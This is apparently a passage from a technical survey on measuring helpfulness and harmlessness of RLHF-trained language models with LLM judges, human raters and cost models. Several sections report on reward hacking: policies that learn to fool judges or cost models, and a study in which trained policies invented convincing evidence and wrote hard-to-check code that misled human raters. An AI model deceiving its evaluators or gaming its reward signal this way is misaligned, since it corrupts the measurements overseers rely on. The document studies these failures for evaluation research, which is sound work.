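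How the training judge had learned mattered more than its measured accuracy. A 4B reasoning judge trained without the gold judge's written analyses agreed with the gold judge almost as well as one trained with them, at 85.1 compared with 85.9. But policies trained with that judge got high ratings only from it. Plausibly, a policy can learn to fool a stronger judge by training against a smaller one that reasons in the same way.

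A stronger judge is therefore not automatically a safe held-out scorer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains policies with either a small Qwen judge or gpt-oss-20b and uses gpt-oss-120b only for evaluation. The policies are not trained directly on the evaluator's scores, but gpt-oss-20b comes from the same model family as the evaluator. GPT-4.1 had no role in training Liu and colleagues' policies but still gave their adversarial outputs high scores. A more capable judge will usually make fewer mistakes on ordinary responses, but that advantage may not extend to responses from a policy that has learned to exploit a weakness the judges share.

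### How far the results apply to helpfulness and harm

The results from mathematics show that a policy can raise a judge's pass rate without improving, and that other judges also accept some of its wrong answers. The specific rates should not be applied to a safety plot, because Wang and Zhou mostly used small models on school mathematics, with low starting accuracy and judges that gave quick verdicts. Safety plots also measure helpfulness, which comes in degrees, and harmfulness, where people can disagree about what counts as harm.

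Zhou's limit on the gap also applies if human labels replace the answer key. If people would call 5% of a policy's responses harmful, a judge's share of harmless responses can exceed the human figure by at most 5 percentage points. Even within this limit, a judge that labels only 1% of those responses harmful would miss at least four fifths of the harmful ones. Researchers should therefore compare the harm rates themselves as well as the gap.

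The best remedy from mathematics is harder to apply to open-ended tasks. When Zhou told a judge to write its own answer before considering the policy's, its false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. A prompt that only asked it to recompute the answer left the rate at 72%. Writing an answer first works because correct answers to a mathematics problem match, whereas good replies to a request for advice can have little in common. Zhou leaves open-ended responses to future work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces known biases into judges for open-ended tasks, so researchers can trace the resulting errors without an answer key.

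Open-ended training doesn't always lead a policy to exploit its judges. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four judges preferred a trained policy to the model it started from in 57% to 62% of comparisons. Human raters also favoured the trained policy, preferring it in 51% of comparisons and the starting model in 9%. The raters were not experts and the test was small, but the gain does not appear to be purely an artefact of the judges.

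Two studies of harmful behaviour also found some support for their judges. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both training rewards and harm scores. On 300 requests, scores from a DeepSeek judge using the same rubric closely matched Claude's and left the comparisons between models unchanged. This makes an error specific to Claude less likely, but both judges could still share a mistake or follow a flaw in the rubric. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which used judges for both rewards and evaluation, found that its evaluation judge ranked 150 responses about as consistently as the human raters did.

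Yue and Vance's results on lost categories suggest a plausible risk for harmlessness axes, such as a judge rejecting all medical questions, but they have not shown that this happens. Their main experiments did not test open-ended responses, and in one attempt at a refusal task, the judges' rejections did not cluster in categories.

### Using several judges

Judges from several families can expose errors that one family makes alone. They should come from families that supplied neither the training judge nor the policy. After re-scoring the saved responses, as with held-out reward models, a researcher should read two sets of them:

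1. The responses on which the judges disagree, starting with those that the training judge rates highly and the others reject.
2. A random sample of the responses on which they agree, taken from each category of prompt and from each policy.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-scores responses with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A response counts as meeting a criterion only if all three models mark it as met. The panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, so people who judge harm without that rubric are still needed to find what the rubric leaves out.

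The random sample matters because judges can make the same errors. In the Zhou run where all three judges accepted the same 55% of the wrong answers, someone who read only the disagreements would have found at most 45% of the wrong answers. An adversarial policy would also do best with responses that every judge accepts, so agreement among judges is a poor reason not to read them.

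## Collecting human ratings that can serve as an axis

People can catch errors that all the judges on a panel share, but they also make their own. Before using human ratings as an axis, a researcher has to decide what the raters will see, what questions they will answer, and how many ratings to collect.

### Prompts and policies

A harmlessness axis needs prompts that could draw out a harmful response, and a helpfulness axis also needs ordinary requests. Dai and colleagues combined prompts written for their 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and 10% of the prompts from each round of red-teaming, in which researchers tried to provoke harmful responses.

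Red-team prompts make harm easier to measure, but the resulting harm rate describes behaviour under attack, not in everyday use. These prompts can also favour one policy over another. Dai and colleagues trained their own policies, but not the baseline, on other prompts from the same red-teaming rounds, so the test prompts resembled those policies' training data.

The raters should see responses from every policy on or near the front, including the baselines and the reference policy. With eight policies, comparing every pair takes 28 sets of comparisons, while comparing each with the reference policy takes only seven. Using only the reference policy for comparison works poorly if it is so weak that all the others beat it 95% of the time. In that case, comparing neighbouring policies on the front directly works better.

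### Comparisons or absolute labels

In a pairwise comparison, one person judges both responses, so it doesn't matter whether they're strict or lenient. But a comparison can't show whether both responses are harmful. If both are safe, asking which is more harmless mostly adds noise.

Comparisons work well for rating helpfulness, but harm is better rated with an absolute label. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds three levels of severity to the harm label. Minor harm is short-term and needs no outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs government or professional intervention, and severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time. These levels can distinguish two policies with the same harm rate.

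The answer options also affect the result. *SimBench* (2025) describes DICES-990, a dataset in which people could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether a chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason. The harm rate depends on whether "unsure" counts as safe, counts as unsafe or is excluded. Win rates similarly depend on how ties are counted. If a policy wins 300 comparisons, loses 200 and ties 500, its win rate is 60% without the ties and 55% if each tie counts as half a win.

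### One question or two

Raters can give one overall preference or judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. When the two qualities conflict, a rater who gives an overall preference must decide how much each matters, and raters may weigh them differently.

Dai and colleagues compared separate judgments of helpfulness and safety with a single overall preference, using responses from their first round of training. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on overall preference.

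These differences are larger than they look, because two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Suppose each rater independently picks the better response with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

The three agreement rates correspond to q values of about 81%, 79% and 74%. Under this model, the single question needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons as the helpfulness question to detect the same true difference between policies.

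The result supports asking raters two separate questions, which a two-axis plot needs anyway. It doesn't show that the separate answers are more accurate, since raters can agree because they make the same mistake. Dai and colleagues also report that, in quality checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the crowdworkers' separate answers but less than 80% of the combined ones. This is weaker evidence because the researchers rejected batches with less than 90% agreement, which may partly explain the higher figure.

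Ji and colleagues collected both separate and single preferences for the same responses and trained policies on each. The policies trained on separate preferences were better. For example, a policy based on Llama 2 beat its starting point on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons when trained on separate preferences, against 88.6% when trained on single preferences. However, they used a different training algorithm for each kind of data, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

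Separate questions need careful instructions. Dai and colleagues learned from their annotation team that crowdworkers could find the artificial separation between the questions hard to understand, so they wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the difference between the two rankings. If the same person answers both questions, the first answer may still influence the second. Assigning the two questions to different raters avoids this.

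### Choosing and screening raters

Bai and colleagues let US crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations were, and about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the early data. Dai and colleagues instead tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' own answers.

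The second approach produces more consistent ratings, but those ratings reflect the researchers' definition of harm. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that demanding complete agreement could introduce their own biases. A researcher who wants to know how the public would judge a policy should screen raters for attention and language skills but not for their opinions about harm.

In Bai and colleagues' study, the team's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 test-set comparisons (95% interval roughly 58% to 68%). The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, possibly because training on many people's choices averages out some individual noise. A single crowdworker's answer is therefore a poor standard for testing a reward model.

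This comparison mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. AI researchers are also not specialists in most kinds of harm, so the comparison can't show how a toxicologist or a suicide-prevention counsellor would differ from the crowd. The best choice of rater probably depends on the harm, because most adults can recognize an insult, but judging whether a recipe for a dangerous chemical would work takes an expert.

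### Ratings per response and blinding

Rating more responses usually gives a better estimate of a policy's average than rating the same responses repeatedly. When raters' choices split evenly between two policies, the correlation between two raters is 2 × agreement − 1, or 0.38 at 69% agreement. If five people rate each of 200 comparisons, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.38, or 2.52, times as large as it would be for 1,000 comparisons rated once each. The 1,000 ratings from the five-rater design are therefore as informative as about 400 comparisons rated once each.

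Measuring disagreement or labeling individual responses reliably still requires several ratings per response. A practical compromise is to have one person rate most responses and five people rate a random subset. DICES-990 collected far more, averaging about 72 ratings per question from a pool of 173 people.

Each rater should rate responses from every policy. If 20 people do most of the rating, collecting more responses from them won't average out their personal habits, so the uncertainty intervals should reflect the number of raters as well as the number of responses.

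Raters should not know which policy wrote a response, and responses should appear in random order. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) hid the source and showed each rater a given question only once, because people might judge it more accurately the second time. Hiding names isn't always enough, since raters may learn to recognize a policy's standard refusal. A researcher can check for this by asking raters at the end to guess which policy wrote the responses.

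### How many ratings each axis needs

For a win rate p from n independent comparisons, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This formula is unreliable when p is close to zero, so the harm rates below use the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

| Measurement | Sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 55% win rate | 200 comparisons | 48.1% to 61.9% |
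| 55% win rate | 1,000 comparisons | 51.9% to 58.1% |
| 2.5% harm rate | 400 responses | 1.4% to 4.5% |
| 2.5% harm rate | 2,000 responses | 1.9% to 3.3% |

With 200 comparisons, the interval includes 50%, so the first policy might not be better. With 1,000, the advantage is clear but could be as small as 2 percentage points.

The intervals for harm are narrower in absolute terms but wide relative to the harm rate. With 400 responses, 10 of them harmful, the upper limit is more than three times the lower one. The relative precision depends mostly on the number of harmful responses. With 10, the standard error is about 1/√10, or 32%, of the harm rate. With 50 harmful responses out of 2,000, it falls to about 14%.

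Rare harm also makes policies hard to compare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 2.5% to 1.25% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 1,840 responses from each policy. Detecting a fall from 50% to 25% takes fewer than 60 from each. The first case is realistic, since human raters put the harm rate of Dai and colleagues' final policy at 2.45%. At three minutes per response, rating 1,840 responses from each of eight policies would take more than 730 hours.

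If none of 400 responses is harmful, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. Adding harder prompts would produce more harmful responses to count, but it would also change what the rate measures.

### When trained policies mislead raters

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct a mistake that raters make consistently. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's preference data that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

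A policy trained on human preferences can learn to exploit such habits. Wen and colleagues tested this with two tasks that have known correct answers. In the first, a version of Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which of two answers was correct. In the second, 10 students with programming experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program from Deepseek-Coder-7B was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

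For 250 questions, each group rated responses written before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, the team used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on general human preferences and the other on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For programming, a solution received a reward if it passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

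| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Rater error, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the raters were not facing harder questions. They also put in at least as much effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained policy. Paying them more for correct decisions did not prevent the mistakes.

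The trained reading policies invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the raters' own tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original policy's program passed 58.3%, yet only the worse program passed every test the rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the policies misled people far less often.

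An axis based on these raters' approval would have shown an improvement that didn't exist. Using raters who didn't supply the training data would not necessarily prevent this, since the raters in this study had no part in training the policies.

### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training setup produced much of the effect. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models didn't see the story, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

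Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and made the policy explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy had stayed near 50%. When they kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning but cut the stories and again withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains most of the failure to learn, though the decline in the original run also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

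In their reply, printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long inputs is common in training software. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback makes policies misleading, and the size of the effect in a well-built system is unknown. It doesn't overturn the finding about the raters, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Raters who could read the passage still approved far more wrong answers after the policy was trained. That is enough reason to measure rater error separately for each policy in a plot.

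Raters may not discover by themselves that a policy is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), helpful advisers were much more persuasive than unhelpful ones when people received feedback (a difference of 36.4, p < 0.001). Without feedback, which most rating tasks don't provide, the study detected no difference (−5.5, p = 0.473).

A researcher can measure the problem by having experts check a random sample of each policy's responses without a time limit. If ordinary raters approve 20% of one policy's wrong answers and 50% of another's, comparing their win rates is not fair. Reporting average response length, and win rates for pairs of similar length, also helps show whether raters favor longer answers.

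### Differences between groups of raters

Some disagreement about harm reflects differences between groups of raters rather than error. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. Conservative participants also gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberal participants did, and Black participants gave higher ratings than White participants did.

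The clearest figures come from images. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated generated images from 0, completely safe, to 4, completely unsafe.

| Rater group | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |

Age made almost no difference to answers to the first question, which averaged 0.96 or 0.97 for all three generations. The wording of the question mattered more. When it changed from harm to the rater to harm to other people, the gap between men and women fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and the gap between White and Black raters fell from 0.43 to 0.20. *Just a strange pic* (2025) suggests that women and non-White raters may have been more sensitive to harm in categories of image that more often depicted them.

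Groups can disagree more sharply about a single image than these averages show. For example, *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that some groups rated an image for the prompt "A person with schizophrenia" 1, while others rated it 4. The gaps between groups may be different for text, so these numbers shouldn't be used to adjust a harmlessness axis for language models.

Every policy needs the same mix of raters. Suppose men supply 80% of the ratings for one policy and 20% for another. Given the averages in the table, the policies would score 0.90 and 1.03 even if their outputs were identical.

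A majority vote can also hide disagreement. If 30% of people consider a response harmful, the majority of a random panel of five would call it safe 84% of the time. A researcher can instead plot the average share of raters who call each response harmful, and report it separately for each group of raters large enough to give a useful estimate. If the front differs between groups, results on a single harmlessness axis depend on whose judgment it represents.

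### What "human-judged" has to specify

The label "human-judged" can describe anything from 20 crowdworkers with their own definitions of harm to a trained team following a 14-category rubric. It can also hide help from AI. Ji and colleagues call their data human preferences, but people and AI annotated it jointly. Before others use human ratings as a standard for reward models or judges, the researcher should publish the following details:

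| Detail | What to report |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Their sources, the share meant to provoke harm, and any overlap with training |
| Question | The exact wording, the answer options, and how ties and "unsure" answers count |
| Raters | How many there were, how the researcher recruited and screened them, their expertise and their relevant demographics |
| Ratings | The number per response and per rater, and the rule for combining them |
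| Conditions | Time limits, reference material, tools, feedback and any AI assistance |
| Blinding | Whether raters knew the policy and whether the order was random |
| Role in training | Whether these raters, or others with the same instructions, supplied training labels or chose checkpoints |
| Reliability | Agreement between raters, and their error rate on each policy's expert-checked responses |

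The error rate for each policy is probably the most important of these, because only it shows whether one policy misled the raters more than another. If one did, a reward model or judge could match the human ratings perfectly and still rank the policies in the wrong order.

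## Comparing training cost models with human harm ratings

A cost model is easier to check against human judgment than a reward model is, because a cost of zero should separate safe responses from harmful ones, and raters can label the same responses that way. In the main historical case, Dai and colleagues trained policies against cost models for three rounds and then asked people to label the results.

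### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

The starting policy was Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with example responses. Each round had four steps:

1. Researchers wrote prompts to provoke harmful responses from the current policy. They skipped this step in the first round.
2. The current policy wrote three to six different responses to each prompt for crowdworkers to label and compare.
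3. The team trained a reward model and a cost model for the round.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the policy with both models. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

The rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3, each trained from the policy before it. GAPO trains with the reward and cost models from the first round.

The team trained unified reward and cost models on an even mix of data from every round, which let them compare all the policies by the same standard. They could not have used these models to train the policies, because the data for each later round depended on the policy from the round before.

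The unified models are only partly independent of the training scorers because they share preference labels and a base model, LLaMA-7B. Their main advantage is the data from later rounds. If Beaver-v1 had learned to write harmful responses that its cost model scored as safe, crowdworkers could have labelled them harmful in the second round, and the unified cost model could have learned from those labels. No later round collected labels on Beaver-v3's responses, so the unified models are probably least able to detect exploitation in this final policy.

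The table shows how often each cost model agreed with the crowdworkers on test data. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher cost to the response that people considered more harmful. Classification accuracy is the share of responses for which the model's cost was on the correct side of zero.

| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Safety-classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
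| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

Noise in the labels limits ranking accuracy. Given how often crowdworkers agreed about safety in the first round, even a perfect cost model would match one worker's choice only about 79% of the time. The unified model's accuracy of 70.44% is only about 9 percentage points below that limit.

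Classification accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points after the first round, probably because the responses became harder to classify. They came from policies that already had some safety training, and some of the prompts targeted those policies' weaknesses. When a researcher asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon, for example, it declined but then discussed knives and guns. A cost model that relies on the wording of a refusal could easily miss the harm in such a response.

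### GPT-4 and people on the two axes

Dai and colleagues fitted Elo scores to comparisons between Alpaca-7B and the three Beaver policies. The table gives Beaver-v3's lead over Alpaca-7B, with the corresponding win rate in brackets.

| Axis | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +244.91 (80.4%) | +363.86 (89.0%) |
| Harmlessness | +268.31 (82.4%) | +237.98 (79.7%) |

GPT-4's scores and the human ratings both show large gains on each axis, and Dai and colleagues call the results "almost consistent". But the human ratings show a bigger improvement in helpfulness than GPT-4's scores do, and a slightly smaller one in harmlessness. On a plot of GPT-4's scores, the policy gains 1.10 Elo points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness, compared with 0.65 on a plot of the human ratings.

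The difference in helpfulness is more likely to be real than the difference in harmlessness. If each win rate came from 1,000 independent comparisons, the 8.7-percentage-point gap in helpfulness would be more than five standard errors, while the 2.7-point gap in harmlessness would be about one and a half.

GPT-4's instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Under the harmlessness prompt, GPT-4 had to reward responses that followed the user's instructions, and responses that were already safe were expected to try to offer more helpful information. GPT-4's harmlessness axis therefore partly measures helpfulness, on which Beaver-v3 had improved a great deal. The crowdworkers had a written guide on how to keep the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings separate.

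The same problem affects a trade-off curve on which both axes are GPT-4 scores. The team trained seven policies on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using multiples from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's ratings, very low and very high multiples improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF. This comparison had no human ratings, so it is unclear whether they would show the same advantage for Safe RLHF.

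### How low harm rates affect a cost-model axis

Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's harmful. Dai and colleagues plot the unified costs of both models' responses but don't report the share above zero, so readers can't directly compare the cost model's harm rates with the human ones.

A simple calculation shows how different they could be. Suppose a cost model classifies 85.8% of harmful responses and 85.8% of safe responses correctly. Then

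reported harm rate = 0.858 × true harm rate + 0.142 × (1 − true harm rate)

If the human labels are correct, this cost model flags 52% of Alpaca-7B's responses and 16% of Beaver-v3's as harmful. For Alpaca-7B, false alarms and missed harms nearly cancel because about half of its responses are harmful. Almost all of Beaver-v3's responses are safe, so false alarms make up 87% of those flagged. From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3, the true harm rate fell to less than a twentieth of its original level, but the flagged rate fell only to a little under a third.

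Even the first-round cost model's accuracy of 95.62%, if it applied equally to safe and harmful responses, would turn 2.45% into 6.6%.

Real classifiers rarely make both kinds of error equally often. Ji and colleagues report separate error rates for their own safety classifier, two versions of Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API. The last two columns below show the results of applying those rates to the human-labelled harm rates of Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3, assuming the same error rates hold for these policies.

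| Classifier | Harmful responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Reported harm, Alpaca-7B | Reported harm, Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 53.1% | 2.5% |
| 85.8% example | 85.8% | 14.2% | 52.2% | 16.0% |
| Ji and colleagues' classifier | 94% | 7.7% | 53.5% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87% | 10.7% | 51.2% | 12.6% |
| Llama Guard | 59% | 5.5% | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

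Ji and colleagues' classifier is 93% accurate overall. Its estimated harm rate nearly matches the human-rated one for Alpaca-7B but is four times as high for Beaver-v3. The Moderation API comes closest to the human-rated harm rate for Beaver-v3, even though it misses 95% of harmful responses. A classifier's match with human ratings on one policy is therefore poor evidence that its estimated harm rate for another policy will be accurate.

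False alarms also make two safe policies hard to compare. Suppose their true harm rates are 2.5% and 1.25%. The rates measured with the example cost model would be 16.0% and 15.1%. Detecting the difference as reliably as before would take about 25,700 responses from each policy with the cost model, compared with about 1,840 with accurate human labels.

Scoring that many responses with a cost model is practical, but a larger sample doesn't correct a difference in false-alarm rates between the policies. If the cost model flagged 15.2% of the safer policy's safe responses and 14.2% of the other's, the safer policy would appear slightly more harmful. A difference this small could arise because only one policy's refusals name the danger.

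### How overoptimization differs

Ordinary classification errors hide part of a real improvement, whereas overoptimization makes an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose another policy gives harmful responses 20% of the time, but as a result of its training, the cost model accepts 90% of them. The cost model also flags 2% of the policy's safe responses. The reported harm rate is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. On a cost-model axis, this policy would look much safer than Beaver-v3, which has a reported rate of 16%, even though it gives harmful responses about eight times as often.

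The cost model can both miss harm and raise false alarms on the same policy, and these errors can partly cancel. A policy may therefore exploit the cost model's weaknesses even when its reported harm rate is close to the human one. To find out, researchers need separate rates of missed harm and false alarms for each policy, which they can also use in a human audit to correct the axis.

The human results are good evidence that Safe RLHF made its policies safer, and that most of the improvement was not an artefact of the cost models. The same may not hold for every policy trained against a cost model, for two reasons. The crowdworkers who labelled the final responses appear to have come from the team that supplied the training labels, so they may have missed some of the same harms. The procedure also collected new labels and trained a new cost model before each round, which made it possible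 to correct errors that the previous policy had exploited. Training a policy for a long time against one frozen cost model doesn't allow this correction.

### Cost scores and safety grades in PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji and colleagues compared cost scores with human safety grades instead of safe or unsafe labels. Annotators graded responses from several models, and grades of 3 or below counted as unsafe. The average cost fell as the safety grade rose and crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, the annotators' boundary between unsafe and safe responses.

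The zero should be near this boundary because the cost model learned from safety labels. Ji and colleagues find the result notable because, they say, the model was trained with a ranking loss, but the loss they print contains only the terms for safe and unsafe labels. The result is therefore better evidence that the training worked as intended than that a ranking score happened to acquire a meaningful zero.

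It is unclear whether the comparison included any policy trained against this cost model. Ji and colleagues say only that they used "multiple models", some of them unlike those that produced the training data. A separate plot of costs and rewards includes the Beaver policies, but Ji and colleagues don't say whether people graded those policies' responses. The comparison therefore supports using the cost model on ordinary responses, but it doesn't show that zero still separates safe responses from harmful ones after a policy has learned to lower its cost scores.

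A cost model can also be well calibrated on one set of responses and poorly calibrated on another with a smaller share of harmful responses. Suppose that half of the responses in the calibration set are harmful, and that the probability of people labeling a response with cost C harmful is sigmoid(C), which is 50% at a cost of zero. Beaver-v3 has about 40 safe responses for every harmful one. If harmful and safe responses each have the same cost distribution as in the calibration set, the probability at zero falls to about 2.5%, and it reaches 50% only at a cost of ln 40, or about 3.7.

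Moving the threshold to 3.7 would reduce the number of mistakes, but the reported harm rate could still be wrong. The cost model would raise fewer false alarms and miss more harmful responses, and these two kinds of error might not cancel out.

### Safe responses scored as unsafe

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model scores many safe responses as unsafe. They support this with a mathematical example and human judgments.

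In the example, two responses are both safe, but annotators consider one slightly more harmful. The safer one has a cost of −0.9. The ranking terms in the loss push up the other response's cost, C, while its safe label pushes it down. Pandit and colleagues count the ranking term once per comparison and the label term once per response. With K responses, they assume K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so the ranking term has (K − 1)/2 times the weight of the label term. The best value of C satisfies

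sigmoid(C) = ((K − 1)/2) × sigmoid(−0.9 − C)

With five responses, C is about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero. The imbalance grows as K increases.

This does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues give. In their loss, every comparison adds a label term for each response as well as a ranking term, so the ranking and label terms have equal weight however many comparisons there are. The equation becomes sigmoid(C) = sigmoid(−0.9 − C), so C is −0.45, which is safe. A second example by Pandit and colleagues puts the safe response where the more harmful one should go in the ranking term. With the order corrected, the loss for that pair is 0.44, not the 12.2 they report.

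The mathematical objection is therefore weak, but a real cost model can still misclassify safe responses if its labels are noisy or if it reacts to alarming words. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, the model declines to help someone obtain sensitive government data, calling social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Safe RLHF's cost model scored this refusal 0.70, which counts as unsafe.

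The human judgments are more informative. The team collected responses from a Safe RLHF policy and its own policy, CS-RLHF, to 1,000 prompts. Two cost models, Safe RLHF's and one the team had trained, then labelled every response. People checked the responses that each model had labelled safe.

The rival cost model classified 786 of the 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, and people agreed on 714 of them. Safe RLHF's own cost model classified only 94 as safe, and people agreed on 86. Safe RLHF's model therefore flagged at least 628 safe responses as unsafe. The table gives human harm rates as ranges because the study reports human verdicts only for responses that a cost model had classified as safe.

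| Policy | Harm rate, Safe RLHF cost model | Harm rate, rival cost model | Harm rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 21.4% | 7.2% to 28.6% |
| CS-RLHF | 77.0% | 10.2% | 5.6% to 15.8% |

This failure is much larger than the one in the 85.8% example. By contrast, Peng and colleagues, who used different prompts, found that Safe RLHF's first-round cost model rated about 91% of a Safe RLHF policy's responses safe. Harder prompts or a different version of the cost model could account for some of the difference. Before treating the result as a general property of cost models, a researcher should also check the input format and the position of zero, since a mistake in either could cause a scorer to flag nearly everything.

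Both cost models still rated CS-RLHF safer than Safe RLHF, and so did people who compared the two policies' responses to 1,172 prompts. They preferred CS-RLHF's response for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. A cost model can therefore badly misjudge the level of harm and still rank two policies correctly.

### The rival cost model

Pandit and colleagues have a stake in the comparison because they propose the rival cost model as a replacement. They built it from Llama-2-7B-chat using 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe but not ranked. Their labelling rule counts any information that could assist harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intention. If the people who checked the responses followed the same rule, the test favoured their model.

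The rival's errors are also more serious than its high precision suggests. It passed 786 Safe RLHF responses as safe, but people judged 72 of them unsafe. At most 286 of that policy's responses were unsafe, so the rival missed at least a quarter of them. For CS-RLHF, it missed 56 of at most 158 unsafe responses, or more than a third.

The second figure is especially relevant because the rival scored responses during CS-RLHF training. These minimums do not show whether training made the rival's misses more common, since each true share could be anywhere from its minimum to 100%. Human labels for the responses that the rival flagged would show whether it did.

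One of the team's trade-off plots measures harm with the rival cost model. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, this cost model rated 106 of CS-RLHF's responses safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. CS-RLHF was trained with the same cost model and Safe RLHF was not, so the plot could overstate the difference between them.

Replacing rankings with labels may also make training less effective. Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's output as the cost signal and found that it improved harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4, much less than their own cost model did. A classifier may be good at counting harmful responses but a poor guide for improving them, particularly if it barely distinguishes between responses that it gives the same label.

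### Cost-model and GPT-4 safety rates for RePO

Peng and colleagues tested RePO, their method for penalizing each harmful response, with a cost model and GPT-4. The cost model, from Safe RLHF's first round, had also supplied the costs for RePO's training. They compared RePO with a released Safe RLHF policy and with SACPO, which uses DPO to train for safety and helpfulness in turn. All the policies started from Alpaca-7B.

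| Policy | Average cost | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

RePO ranks first under both scorers, but the order of Safe RLHF and SACPO reverses. Safe RLHF is 10 percentage points ahead of SACPO under the cost model and 8 points behind it under GPT-4. Overoptimization would produce this pattern. The first-round cost model helped train Beaver-v1, from which the later Beaver policies descend, whereas SACPO trains on preferences without optimizing a cost model's scores.

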